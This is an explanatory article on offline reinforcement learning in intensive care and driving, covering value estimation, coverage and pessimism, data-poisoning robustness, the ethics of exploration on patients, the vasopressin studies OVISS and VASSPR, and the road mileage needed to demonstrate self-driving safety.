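# Offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and driving: why it learns from recorded data and how that data can be corrupted

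## Learning from recorded decisions instead of trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The program receives a numerical score for what happens and looks for the way of deciding that earns the highest total. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of records of decisions that people or other programs have already made, along with their results.

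Medicine and driving are the standard examples of offline reinforcement learning. Hospitals and cars already produce many records, and the doctors and drivers are mostly skilled, whereas an untrained program that experimented would put lives at risk. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the appeal of the offline method. An early medical case was the AI Clinician, which Komorowski trained to suggest doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to find out when doctors should start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The program recommended starting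 it more often than the clinicians had.

### What a record contains

The discussion below uses two examples, one medical and one about driving. The medical example is modeled on *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, in which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an offline learner to choose daily doses of steroids, drugs that reduce inflammation. The driving example is invented, as are the specific figures in both.

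| Part of the record | Intensive care | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| State (s) | Day 2: heart rate 96, systolic blood pressure 105, blood glucose 150, and 14 other items such as age and weight | Speed 50 km/h, 30 m behind a lorry that is slowing down |
| Action (a) | Steroids equivalent to 200 mg of hydrocortisone | Brake gently |
| Reward (r) | 0 today; at the end, +1 for survival or −1 for death | +0.1 for half a second without incident; −10 for a collision |
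| Next state (s′) | The same 17 items on day 3 | Speed 46 km/h, 29 m behind the lorry |

A transition, written (s, a, r, s′), consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the dataset is a long list of transitions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records, which here is the way the doctors or drivers actually acted.

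People choose what goes into the state and the reward, and these choices affect what the system learns. The AI Clinician's developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The vasopressin study used 14 variables and a reward of −20 for death and +1 for each reduction in the dose of another blood-pressure drug. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies for clinicians, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) object that many small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for a death. With the vasopressin study's rewards, ignoring any discount for delay, twenty dose reductions are enough to offset that penalty.

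### Acting, reading records and copying

An online learner acts, observes the reward and the next state, adjusts its policy, and acts again with the adjusted policy. An offline learner also aims for a policy that earns as much reward as possible once it is in use, but it learns without this loop. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, defines it as learning from a dataset collected once, without interacting with the environment until training is over.

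A simpler way to use the same records is to imitate the decisions in them, which researchers call imitation learning or behavioural cloning. The program ignores the reward and the next state, and learns to predict from the current state what action the doctor or driver would have taken. This is comparatively safe, because the program rarely does anything that the recorded humans did not do. For the same reason, it often cannot do better than they did, as *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, which is a serious limit when the records come from people who were not experts.

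Offline reinforcement learning can in principle outperform the behaviour policy, because it can combine the good part of one record with the good part of another. Levine and colleagues give the example of a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It can probably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without any new practice. Combining patient records in this way depends on how the learner assigns a value to an action.

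### Working backwards from outcomes

A value function gives the total future reward that the program can expect from a given starting point. The version that matters most here, written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties each value to the values one step later:

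Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available in the next state. The equation averages over possible next states because the same treatment does not always lead to the same one. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. Zhang, Liang and colleagues set it at 0.99, so survival a week away still counts almost fully.

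An example with three invented patients shows how this works. Patient 1 is unstable on the first day, receives a moderate dose of steroids, and is recovering on the second day. The doctor then gives a large dose and the patient dies. Patient 2 arrives already recovering, receives no steroids and survives. Patient 3 is unstable, receives no steroids and dies. The learner works backward from the final outcomes. In the recovering state, giving no steroids is worth +1 and giving a large dose is worth −1. In the unstable state, a moderate dose brought no immediate reward but led to the recovering state, where the best action is worth +1, so its value is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Giving an unstable patient no steroids is worth −1. The resulting policy is to give a moderate dose while the patient is unstable and none once the patient is recovering. No patient in the data received that sequence of treatments.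 A program that copied the doctors would have given recovering patients the fatal large dose half the time.

Three patients are too few to support a conclusion, and a real learner averages over thousands of transitions, repeating the calculation until the values settle. Even with more data, the learner can treat patients 1 and 2 as interchangeable once both are "recovering" only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Statisticians call this the Markov assumption. Murray and colleagues point out that the vasopressin study did not capture several things that affect survival in sepsis, including which antibiotics the patient received. If patient 2 did well because of prompt antibiotics, the learner was wrong to combine part of that patient's record with part of patient 1's.

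### Why rarely seen actions look too good

With 17 measurements, hardly any two patients are in exactly the same state, so modern learners train a neural network to estimate Q(s, a) instead of keeping a table of values. The network produces an estimate for any state and action, including combinations that never occurred in the data.

Suppose that in the driving data every driver who came up behind the slowing lorry braked, and that the records put the value of braking at about 4. Nobody swerved onto the hard shoulder, so the network's value for swerving has no record to correct it. If that value is 1, the error does no harm, because the learner still chooses to brake. If it is 6, the "max" in the Bellman equation selects it, and the false 6 enters the value of whatever the driver did half a second earlier, then the value of the action before that. Errors do not cancel out, because the maximum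 ignores underestimates and selects overestimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that this can happen even in a plain table with no neural network, where the entry for an untried action keeps its arbitrary starting number and the maximum may select it.

This problem comes from distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those in which the program must judge or act. It affects both training, as with the swerve, and use, because a new policy leads to states that the old one seldom reached. Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect on use with a known result about copying. Suppose a program chooses wrongly in 1 percent of situations like those in its records. One wrong choice can put the car where no recorded driver ever was, and the 1 percent rate no longer holds there. Over H decisions, the best general upper limit on the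 number of errors therefore grows with 0.01 × H². If the program is allowed to drive and an expert marks the right action in the situations it reaches, the limit grows with 0.01 × H. For 100 decisions, the first formula gives 100 errors and the second gives 1.

An experiment that Levine and colleagues reproduce from earlier work shows the effect on training. An algorithm designed for online use was trained on a fixed dataset to make a simulated robot run. The robot's performance improved at first and then fell sharply, and a larger dataset did not generally prevent the fall. Such algorithms can sometimes work offline. One learned to grasp objects with a robot arm from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the real arm improved it considerably.

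### Coverage and pessimism

How much an offline learner can safely conclude depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the states a policy would meet and the actions it would take. A common measure is the coverage coefficient C\*. For each combination of state and action, divide how often the best policy would produce it by how often it appears in the data; C\* is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy would withhold steroids from recovering patients in 10 percent of all its decisions, and that combination makes up 1 percent of the records, C\* is at least 10. If the data come from the best policy itself, C\* is 1. If the data lack a combination that the best policy needs, C\* is infinite. Steier (2026) states in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of mathematical guarantees, that in this case no amount of data ensures improvement without further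 assumptions.

The usual remedy for thin coverage is pessimism, which means marking down the estimated value of actions for which the dataset holds little evidence:

pessimistic value = estimated value − penalty(s, a)

The penalty is large where records are few. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version in which the penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of matching records. For a simplified example, suppose the penalty is 5 divided by that square root, and an unseen action counts as having one record. The estimated value of braking behind the lorry, which has 400 records, drops from 4 to 3.75. The estimated value of swerving, which has no records, drops from 6 to 1, so the learner brakes. Pessimism also means that the records need to cover only the actions that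 a good policy would use, not every possible action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough clean data, a pessimistic learner of the kind they study will find the best policy among those that the dataset covers.

Other methods keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. This controls the errors, but a policy close to that of mediocre doctors may be far from the best one that their records could support. If the constraint is strict enough, the learned policy simply imitates the recorded decisions.

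Is the extra machinery worth it, then? Kumar and colleagues derived ceilings on how far each approach can fall short of the best policy, for tasks where the total reward has a fixed limit. Leaving out logarithmic factors, with |S| states, N records and an effective horizon H of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the ceilings are:

- Imitation: (C\* − 1) × H/2 + |S| × H/N
- Pessimistic offline learning: √(C\* × |S| × H/N) + C\* × |S| × H/N

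As N grows, the ceiling for offline learning falls to zero, but the ceiling for imitation does not, because (C\* − 1) × H/2 does not depend on N and more records of the same mediocre decisions do not make those decisions better. With perfect expert data, C\* is 1, imitation is already about as good as any method can be in the worst case, and offline learning has no general advantage. Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, mazes and Atari games, offline learning did significantly better than imitation when rewards were rare or the recorded behaviour was noisy. Sepsis data look like a favourable case for offline learning, because the only reward comes at the end of a stay and doctors disagree about steroids. The advantage is probably smaller for ordinary driving by competent drivers.

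Estimates of a policy's performance can be wrong even when the policy was trained pessimistically. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method that lowers the values of actions outside the dataset. They estimated from the records alone that its policy would achieve an average reward of 1.94 per patient, compared with 1.84 for the clinicians. But 38.6 percent of the 3,070 patients in the main dataset died, so with rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the clinicians' average should be about 0.23. A variant of the reward added small bonuses for daily improvement, but even the maximum bonus every day for a week would leave the average below 1.3. Unless the published figures use some other scale, the evaluation overrated both policies.

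### When the record itself is wrong

The records discussed so far have been sparse in places but accurate. In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately falsifies training data to change what the program learns. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a test-time attack, in which the training data are clean and the attacker deceives the finished policy while it is operating.

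Ordinary pessimism gives little protection against poisoning, because its penalty depends on the number of records, and false records count as much as true ones. For example, a file might show that 75 of 100 patients survived on treatment A and 450 of 900 survived on treatment B. Treatment A may really save three patients in four, or it may save one in four and somebody changed 50 deaths into survivals. The file would be the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can tell them apart. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a case of this form to prove that, where coverage is incomplete, an offline algorithm that learns reliably from clean data cannot also withstand corruption unless it knows whether the data are corrupted.

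An online learner, which is free to act, could give each treatment to 500 new patients. If A truly saves one in four, about 125 of the 500 patients given A would survive. Even if somebody falsified another 50 results in A's favour, its apparent survival rate would reach only 35 percent, well below B's 50. The online learner would therefore discover that the old records were wrong, but an offline learner cannot make that check because it cannot try A again.

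## Why a learning program cannot experiment freely on patients

Giving treatments A and B to 500 new patients each would expose the falsified record, but because A saves only half as many people as B, about 125 patients in the first group would die who would have lived on B. A program that learned by trial and error would keep running comparisons like this for every treatment whose value was still unsettled. The argument against allowing it has four premises:

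1. To learn by trial, a program must sometimes choose actions that may be worse than current care.
2. In medicine, some of the resulting harm is irreversible.
3. Outcomes arrive late and patients are few, so finding out which actions are worse takes a long time and many people.
4. Researchers may try a treatment on patients only with their consent, or with an ethics board's permission to do without it, and only under clinical equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better.

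The conclusion is that nobody should let a program choose its own experiments on patients. All four premises largely hold in intensive care. But medicine routinely experiments on patients, so we need to specify which experiments the premises rule out.

### The price of trying things

The simplest online learners usually take the action that looks best and otherwise pick one at random. In the steroid study by Zhang and colleagues, the program chose one of ten dose levels each day for up to seven days. If a program like that learned online and chose its dose at random on one day in ten, 52 percent of the patients who stayed the full week would receive at least one random dose (1 − 0.9⁷), and some of those would be large doses for people who needed none.

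A competent designer would limit the program's experiments, for example to doses that doctors already use and that still have some chance of being the best. Current care is not a safe baseline either. For years the standard advice for septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, was to start with 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describe a trial in Africa in which patients who received aggressive fluid treatment had worse breathing and more deaths, though the hospitals there had fewer resources than a modern intensive care unit. An untried action may well be better than the usual one, but the program cannot know this beforehand, so people who know some medicine have to set sensible limits on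 what it tries.

Online learners are usually judged by their total reward over all attempts, but this measure is unsuitable when harm is irreversible because it lets better results later make up for early failures. That is reasonable for a robot arm that can pick up a block it dropped, but a patient who dies during the early failures doesn't benefit from the later improvement.

Ordinary clinical trials make the same trade whenever one treatment turns out worse, so irreversible harm alone is not enough reason to rule out experiments. Researchers can limit the harm by checking the results early. With treatments A and B, the gap of 25 percentage points would usually be clear after 100 patients on each, and stopping then would mean about 25 extra deaths instead of 125. Early stopping helps much less when the difference is small or the deaths come weeks later.

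### Slow outcomes and small numbers

Small differences are normal in intensive care. The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) compared two rules for when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the drug doctors give first to raise blood pressure. In *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) calculated that enrolling about 2,050 patients over 16 months would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in 28-day deaths from 33.0 to 27.6 percent. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large would take about 8,200 patients.

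A learning program has many more options to compare than a trial of two rules does. In each of its 750 patient states, the AI Clinician chose among 25 actions, which combined five dose ranges for fluids with five for drugs that raise blood pressure, giving 18,750 combinations of state and action. A learner does not need a separate trial for each combination, since one patient passes through many states and the learner can apply some of what it learns in one state to similar states. But each patient still provides only one survival outcome.

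Signals that change within hours, such as blood pressure and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), could let the program learn faster, but improving them may not save lives. Murray and colleagues report that in randomised trials vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the need for other blood-pressure drugs, while the pooled relative risk of death was 0.95, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which is consistent with no benefit. A program learning online from blood pressure would soon have favoured vasopressin without finding out whether it prevented deaths.

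Scores built from hourly signals can also rate a death as highly as a recovery. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the vasopressin study of the same name by Kalimouttou and colleagues, points out that the reward also gave +1 for each hour survived. Leaving the other rewards aside, a patient who recovers enough to move to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores 24. A patient who dies after 44 hours also scores 24, which is 44 points for the hours survived minus the 20-point penalty for death.

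Outside intensive care, outcomes often come quickly. A phone app that prompts people to take a walk can measure within the hour whether they did. In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise each participant repeatedly. The app might decide by chance whether to send a prompt at each of five moments a day, so 50 people over 40 days would supply 10,000 randomised decisions. The REINFORCE trial of 2024, which Kalimouttou and colleagues cite, used reinforcement learning to personalise messages to patients about taking medication, where the worst likely result of a badly chosen message is that the patient ignores it.

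### Consent and equipoise

A doctor owes each patient the best known treatment, so treatments can ethically be assigned at random only while nobody knows which is best, a condition called equipoise. The timing of vasopressin clearly meets this condition. Guidelines recommend adding it when norepinephrine is not working well enough, but they set no evidence-based norepinephrine dose at which to add it, and practice varies widely. In the OVISS data, doctors in the California hospitals typically added it when norepinephrine reached 0.14 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), compared with 0.6 in a Pennsylvania hospital system.

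The ethics board waived the requirement for patient consent in VASSPR, partly because doctors often have to start these drugs within minutes. The board also judged the added risk to be minimal. Both starting rules lay within usual care, the treating doctor could overrule either rule for any patient, and the study used only data that the hospitals collected anyway. Patients in the intensive care units received information about the trial.

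A hospital system can assign thousands of people to earlier or later vasopressin without asking them, and a program could probably do the same if a doctor were able to intervene. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot in which software in the electronic health record randomises about 300 patients to one timing or the other. But the VASSPR board approved two named strategies, and a program that explores on its own cannot give a board such a list. The grounds for waiving consent would disappear the first time the program tried something outside usual care.

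A program that learns during the experiment raises a harder problem. Suppose that after 300 patients it estimates a 60 percent chance that starting vasopressin early is better. It may still need to start some patients late to learn more. Equipoise normally refers to the state of expert opinion, which a 60 percent estimate would hardly settle, so the experiment could arguably continue. But the next patient might still prefer the option with the better odds. Some adaptive trials gradually assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

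### Experiments with limits

The alternatives to free exploration differ mainly in who decides what to try.

| Kind of experiment | What it can try | What can change on the way | Who bears the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program exploring on its own | Any action open to it | Everything, as its estimates change | Patients |
| Conventional randomised trial | A few treatments named in a protocol | Little, though a safety board can recommend stopping | Patients, within limits set by reviewers |
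| Adaptive trial | Treatments named in a protocol | Group sizes, total size or the list of treatments, by rules written beforehand | Patients, within limits set by reviewers |
| Micro-randomised trial | Low-risk prompts | Usually little | Participants, mildly |
| Patient simulator | Anything | Everything | Nobody, until someone uses the policy |

Clinical trials do use stopping rules. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial of giving patients less fluid and starting blood-pressure drugs earlier, which ended after enrolling about two-thirds of the planned patients because it had become unlikely to show a difference.

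A patient simulator is a model that predicts how a body will respond to treatment, so a program can try harmful treatments as often as it needs to without hurting real patients. This works best where the physiology is well understood. A study by Jafar and colleagues (2024), also cited in OVISS, reports both simulated and clinical results for a reinforcement learning system that advises people with diabetes who take several injections a day. Sepsis is harder to simulate. A simulator built from hospital records has the same gaps in coverage as an offline learner.

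Kalimouttou and colleagues argue that even a trial with three or four groups cannot cover all the reasonable ways of using a drug like vasopressin. This argument is fair when the aim is to search for a good policy, but weaker when the aim is to test one that already exists. In the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and started blood-pressure drugs early in patients with a particular pattern of readings. This is a full policy, because the action depends on the patient's state. Researchers tested it as a whole, and the patients treated this way needed organ support for a shorter time.

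The four premises therefore justify the fairly narrow conclusion that people, not the program, should decide what to try where mistakes can kill. They don't rule out trials that people design and supervise, and they give no reason to think that old records can answer the question a trial would have answered. Records may be misleading even when they are the only safe thing to learn from. Vasopressin is a rare case in which researchers have tried both learning from records and running trials.

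### What the records recommended

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained their program on the records of 3,608 patients treated at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after shock began, the program chose whether to start vasopressin. The researchers then compared its advice with what doctors had done for 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from three outside datasets: one hospital in Boston, 208 hospitals across the United States, and the Pennsylvania system.

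In the outside datasets, doctors gave vasopressin to 31 percent of patients, while the program would have given it to 87 percent. The program would also have started it earlier, typically at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min rather than the doctors' 0.37. Patients whose treatment matched the program's advice had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 33 percent of patients would otherwise die, that ratio corresponds to about 28.5 percent dying.

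A program that learns from medical records compares patients whom doctors had reasons to treat differently. A factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome is a confounder, and in sepsis the obvious one is how ill the patient is. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, an article from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, reports that patients who began vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 28 micrograms per minute had nearly twice the odds of death of those who began at 9. Patients on a high dose are also sicker, so this difference does not show that the delay killed them. Once the researchers adjusted for severity, the number of hours between the onset of shock and the first vasopressin made no significant difference.

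Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for confounding. They adjusted for many measures of severity and ran checks designed to reveal false effects, which found none. They also calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both the treatment and the risk of death by about 46 percent each. Such a factor is plausible, because the data left out antibiotics. They also suggest that early vasopressin may partly be a sign of more vigilant care.

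Other details make the result look fragile. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The result was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. There was also little direct evidence about the program's exact timing. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin at some point and for whom the program recommended it, only 338, or 14 percent, received it in the hour the program would have chosen. According to The Bottom Line, the learning method did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, so it lacked the pessimism that normally guards against overestimating the value of such actions.

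Some clinicians nevertheless took a practical lesson from the study. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes this decision better than clinicians do, but did show that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier. *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock*, a summary of pooled research, also links an earlier start to lower mortality in observational studies, but notes that no one had firmly established a survival benefit.

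The older randomised evidence could not settle the question. The best-known trial, VASST, had 778 patients, and according to NEJM Clinician, those in the vasopressin group received the drug an average of 11.9 hours after qualifying for the trial. The trial could easily have missed a benefit from starting within the first few hours.

### What the experiment found

VASSPR directly tested when to start vasopressin in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Nurses started it when the dose of norepinephrine or equivalent drugs reached a threshold of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. Each hospital began with a randomly chosen threshold and switched thresholds every month. One hospital began in February 2024 and the other twelve in June, and enrolment ran until the end of July 2025.

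The trial required a lot of work from its hospitals. Staff built a special order into the prescribing system, along with pop-up reminders for doctors who had not used it. Reviewers checked the medical records without knowing which strategy each patient had been assigned, and the team looked up later deaths in state and federal files. An independent board reviewed safety every six months. In January 2025 it also made one formal check for a difference in effectiveness and recommended continuing the trial.

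The trial enrolled 3,959 adults, nearly twice the planned number, and its results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), survival and recovery over 28 days did not differ significantly between the two strategies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, was slightly more common with the early start. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding the drug.

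After VASSPR, the simple lesson from OVISS that earlier vasopressin saves lives looks wrong, or at least much exaggerated. An odds ratio of 0.81, read as the effect of treatment, would mean a drop in deaths of about 4.5 percentage points. With 3,959 patients, and ignoring their grouping by hospital, the trial should have had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 4 points, so it had a reasonable chance of finding a benefit of the size that the records suggested. However, doctors could depart from the assigned strategy, and the planners expected about three in ten patients never to reach even the lower threshold. Both would make any real effect look smaller. VASSPR also did not test the program's rule, which weighed each patient's condition and typically started at a dose between the two thresholds, so it remains unknown whether a rule tailored to each patient would do better.

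Newer records have not settled this question. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, followed 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin at 0.25 µg/kg/min. When doctors followed the protocol, 30.6 percent of patients died, compared with 52.6 percent when doctors started the drug too early or held it back too long. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, developed in 47.4 percent of the patients who started too early and 13.2 percent of those who were made to wait too long. That comparison covers only 57 people, and de Nadal warns that confounding could account for the findings. Taken at face value, they would be evidence against the early start that the OVISS program recommended.

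### Learned policies at the bedside

In 2018 the developers of the AI Clinician concluded that its choices were on average better than those of human doctors. Eight years later, the evidence for such programs still comes mostly from old patient records. In their May 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues describe most of the data on reinforcement learning and related methods for managing fluids in sepsis as retrospective and suited to generating hypotheses. The steroid policy that Zhang and colleagues published that August had also been tested only on past patients' records. Hospitals do use AI when treating sepsis patients, but mostly to warn staff. In five emergency departments, a system of automatic monitoring, specialist nurses and remote consultations raised compliance with a standard set of treatment steps from 68.4 to 78.3 percent. The software helped staff notice sepsis, and staff still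 chose the treatment.

Researchers could test a learned policy fairly without letting the program explore. They could freeze the policy, show its recommendations to the doctors of one randomly chosen group of patients, and compare those patients' survival with that of patients whose doctors saw no recommendations. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside, and The Bottom Line favours a real-world evaluation in which a person checks each decision for danger. The work done for VASSPR should make such trials cheaper, since the same hospitals are already using its systems to launch others. But a frozen policy would still have any errors it learned from the records, and the patients in its first trial would be the first people those errors could hurt.

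## Why a learning program cannot experiment freely on public roads

If a car learned by trial and error in traffic, its mistakes would hurt pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, and nobody can ask for their consent beforehand. Researchers often combine this safety objection with objections about time and cost. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, write that learning to drive by reinforcement takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads, an objection about both danger and time. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, name safety and the cost of gathering experience as a single barrier.

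The danger of learning to drive by trial and error is greatest at the start of training, when the program cannot steer. Learning is slowest near the end, when the program drives well and the serious crashes it most needs to avoid rarely happen. The cost depends mainly on whether the driving is real or simulated.

### How an untrained program drives

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) gave random steering and speed commands to a real car, a two-seat electric Renault. The safety driver had to take over every 7.35 metres on average. At 10 km/h, the speed limit in their experiment, the car covers that distance in 2.6 seconds. At 50 km/h it would take about half a second, which is too short for most people to react.

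Simulated drivers also start out bad and can stay bad for a long time. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy from scratch in Gigaflow, a very fast traffic simulator built at Apple. After 100 million steps, or nearly a year of continuous driving, the cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing when they had to merge around an obstruction.

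Yet Kendall and colleagues successfully trained their car online. The program's reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver intervened. The better version, which first compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers, learned to follow the lane after 11 attempts. These took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres in total. The car then drove the whole 250-metre test road without help. A version that worked from the raw image needed 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to intervene once in the test.

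This experiment shows that a car can be trained by trial and error on a road, but the researchers made it safe by removing most of the dangers of driving. The road was private, the car was slow, and the only task was to stay in the lane. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team could stop and erase that attempt from the program's training, so it learned nothing about traffic. They had also already found suitable settings for the learning algorithm in a simulator. A safety driver can correct a car that drifts slowly towards a verge, but would have much less chance of correcting one that swerves at a junction.

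### Cost

Simulated driving in Gigaflow costs less than $5 per million kilometres at public cloud prices. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, so it costs less than about $8,000. Driving the same distance in a real car would cost $800 million, assuming a running cost of 50 cents per kilometre and leaving out the safety driver's wages.

That difference is large, but expense is the weakest of the three objections to learning on the road. Robotaxi companies already drive hundreds of millions of miles, and passengers pay for some of them. However, a company could not easily sell rides in a car that is still experimenting with how to drive.

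Simulation can also take a lot of computation. Gigaflow needs little because it represents the world as positions, speeds and lane markings and doesn't render images. A program that drives from camera images needs a simulator that renders them, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a general tension between a simulator's speed and its fidelity. Noguchi and Yamamoto, who work at Toyota, give the computation required as a main reason to learn offline. Developers usually have to adjust the reward many times, and an online learner has to drive through the simulator again after each change, while an offline learner can reuse the same records.

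### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The rate they used for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has exactly that rate and deaths occur independently of each other, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is:

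P(no deaths) = e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n)

A car that is no safer than a human can have a lucky run, so the test has to be long enough to make such luck unlikely. Setting the chance at 5 percent gives:

n = ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Driving that distance without a death gives 95 percent confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

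Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer, unless it is far safer. Suppose its true death rate is 20 percent lower. Over 5 billion miles, one would expect about 54.5 deaths at the human rate and 43.6 at the car's, a gap of 10.9. A count that averages 43.6 typically varies by about 6.6 (its square root), and 95 percent confidence requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 10.9, so 5 billion miles is just enough. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the RAND study, gives the distance as 500 billion miles, which looks like a misprint.

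The human death rate has changed little since then. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025, which makes the required distance 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would make the distance 303 million miles.

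The fleets have changed far more. Kalra and Paddock expected the test fleets of their day to need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distances. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, it would have passed the RAND distance of 275 million miles in early July. A fleet driving at that pace from the start would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 5 billion miles would still take about 25 years.

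Passing 275 million miles does not settle how safe Waymo's cars are. Waymo's published comparison does not count deaths separately, and the company says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. It also advises against comparing its cars with the national average, because crash rates vary so much from place to place. Its own comparison covers ordinary streets in the cities where it operates, not freeways.

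More common events are easier to measure. Over the same 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, while average human drivers in those areas would have been in about 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024. The human figure for any injury includes an estimate for crashes that nobody reported to the police, and neither comparison covers driving in heavy snow, but these details can't easily explain such large gaps.

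### Proving safety and learning to drive

The RAND calculation, sometimes cited as a reason why a program cannot learn on the road, is about testing a finished car. Kendall's program learned to stay in a lane in under 200 metres. Gigaflow gives a better idea of the distance needed for complex traffic. Its policy mastered many of the harder skills, such as merging three streams of traffic without lights, only after 90 million to 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres), and at its 2026 pace it would need about five years to cover the distance of a full Gigaflow run, which the simulator finishes in under ten days. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a learner that starts with some knowledge of driving might need much less experience.

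Rare crashes slow learning in another way. Kendall and colleagues note that as the car improves, the safety driver intervenes less often, so the program gets less information about what it still does wrong. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, which the RAND study also used, a program would crash about once every 526,000 miles on average. It could learn from near misses and hard braking instead, but these have the same weakness as blood pressure in intensive care, since a program that loses points for braking hard may learn to brake too late.

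Testing and learning also interfere with each other. The RAND calculation assumes that the car's death rate stays the same throughout the test. An online learner keeps changing its policy, so miles driven by last month's version are only indirect evidence about this month's version. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions when it compares crash rates, but it approves each new version separately before using it on the road.

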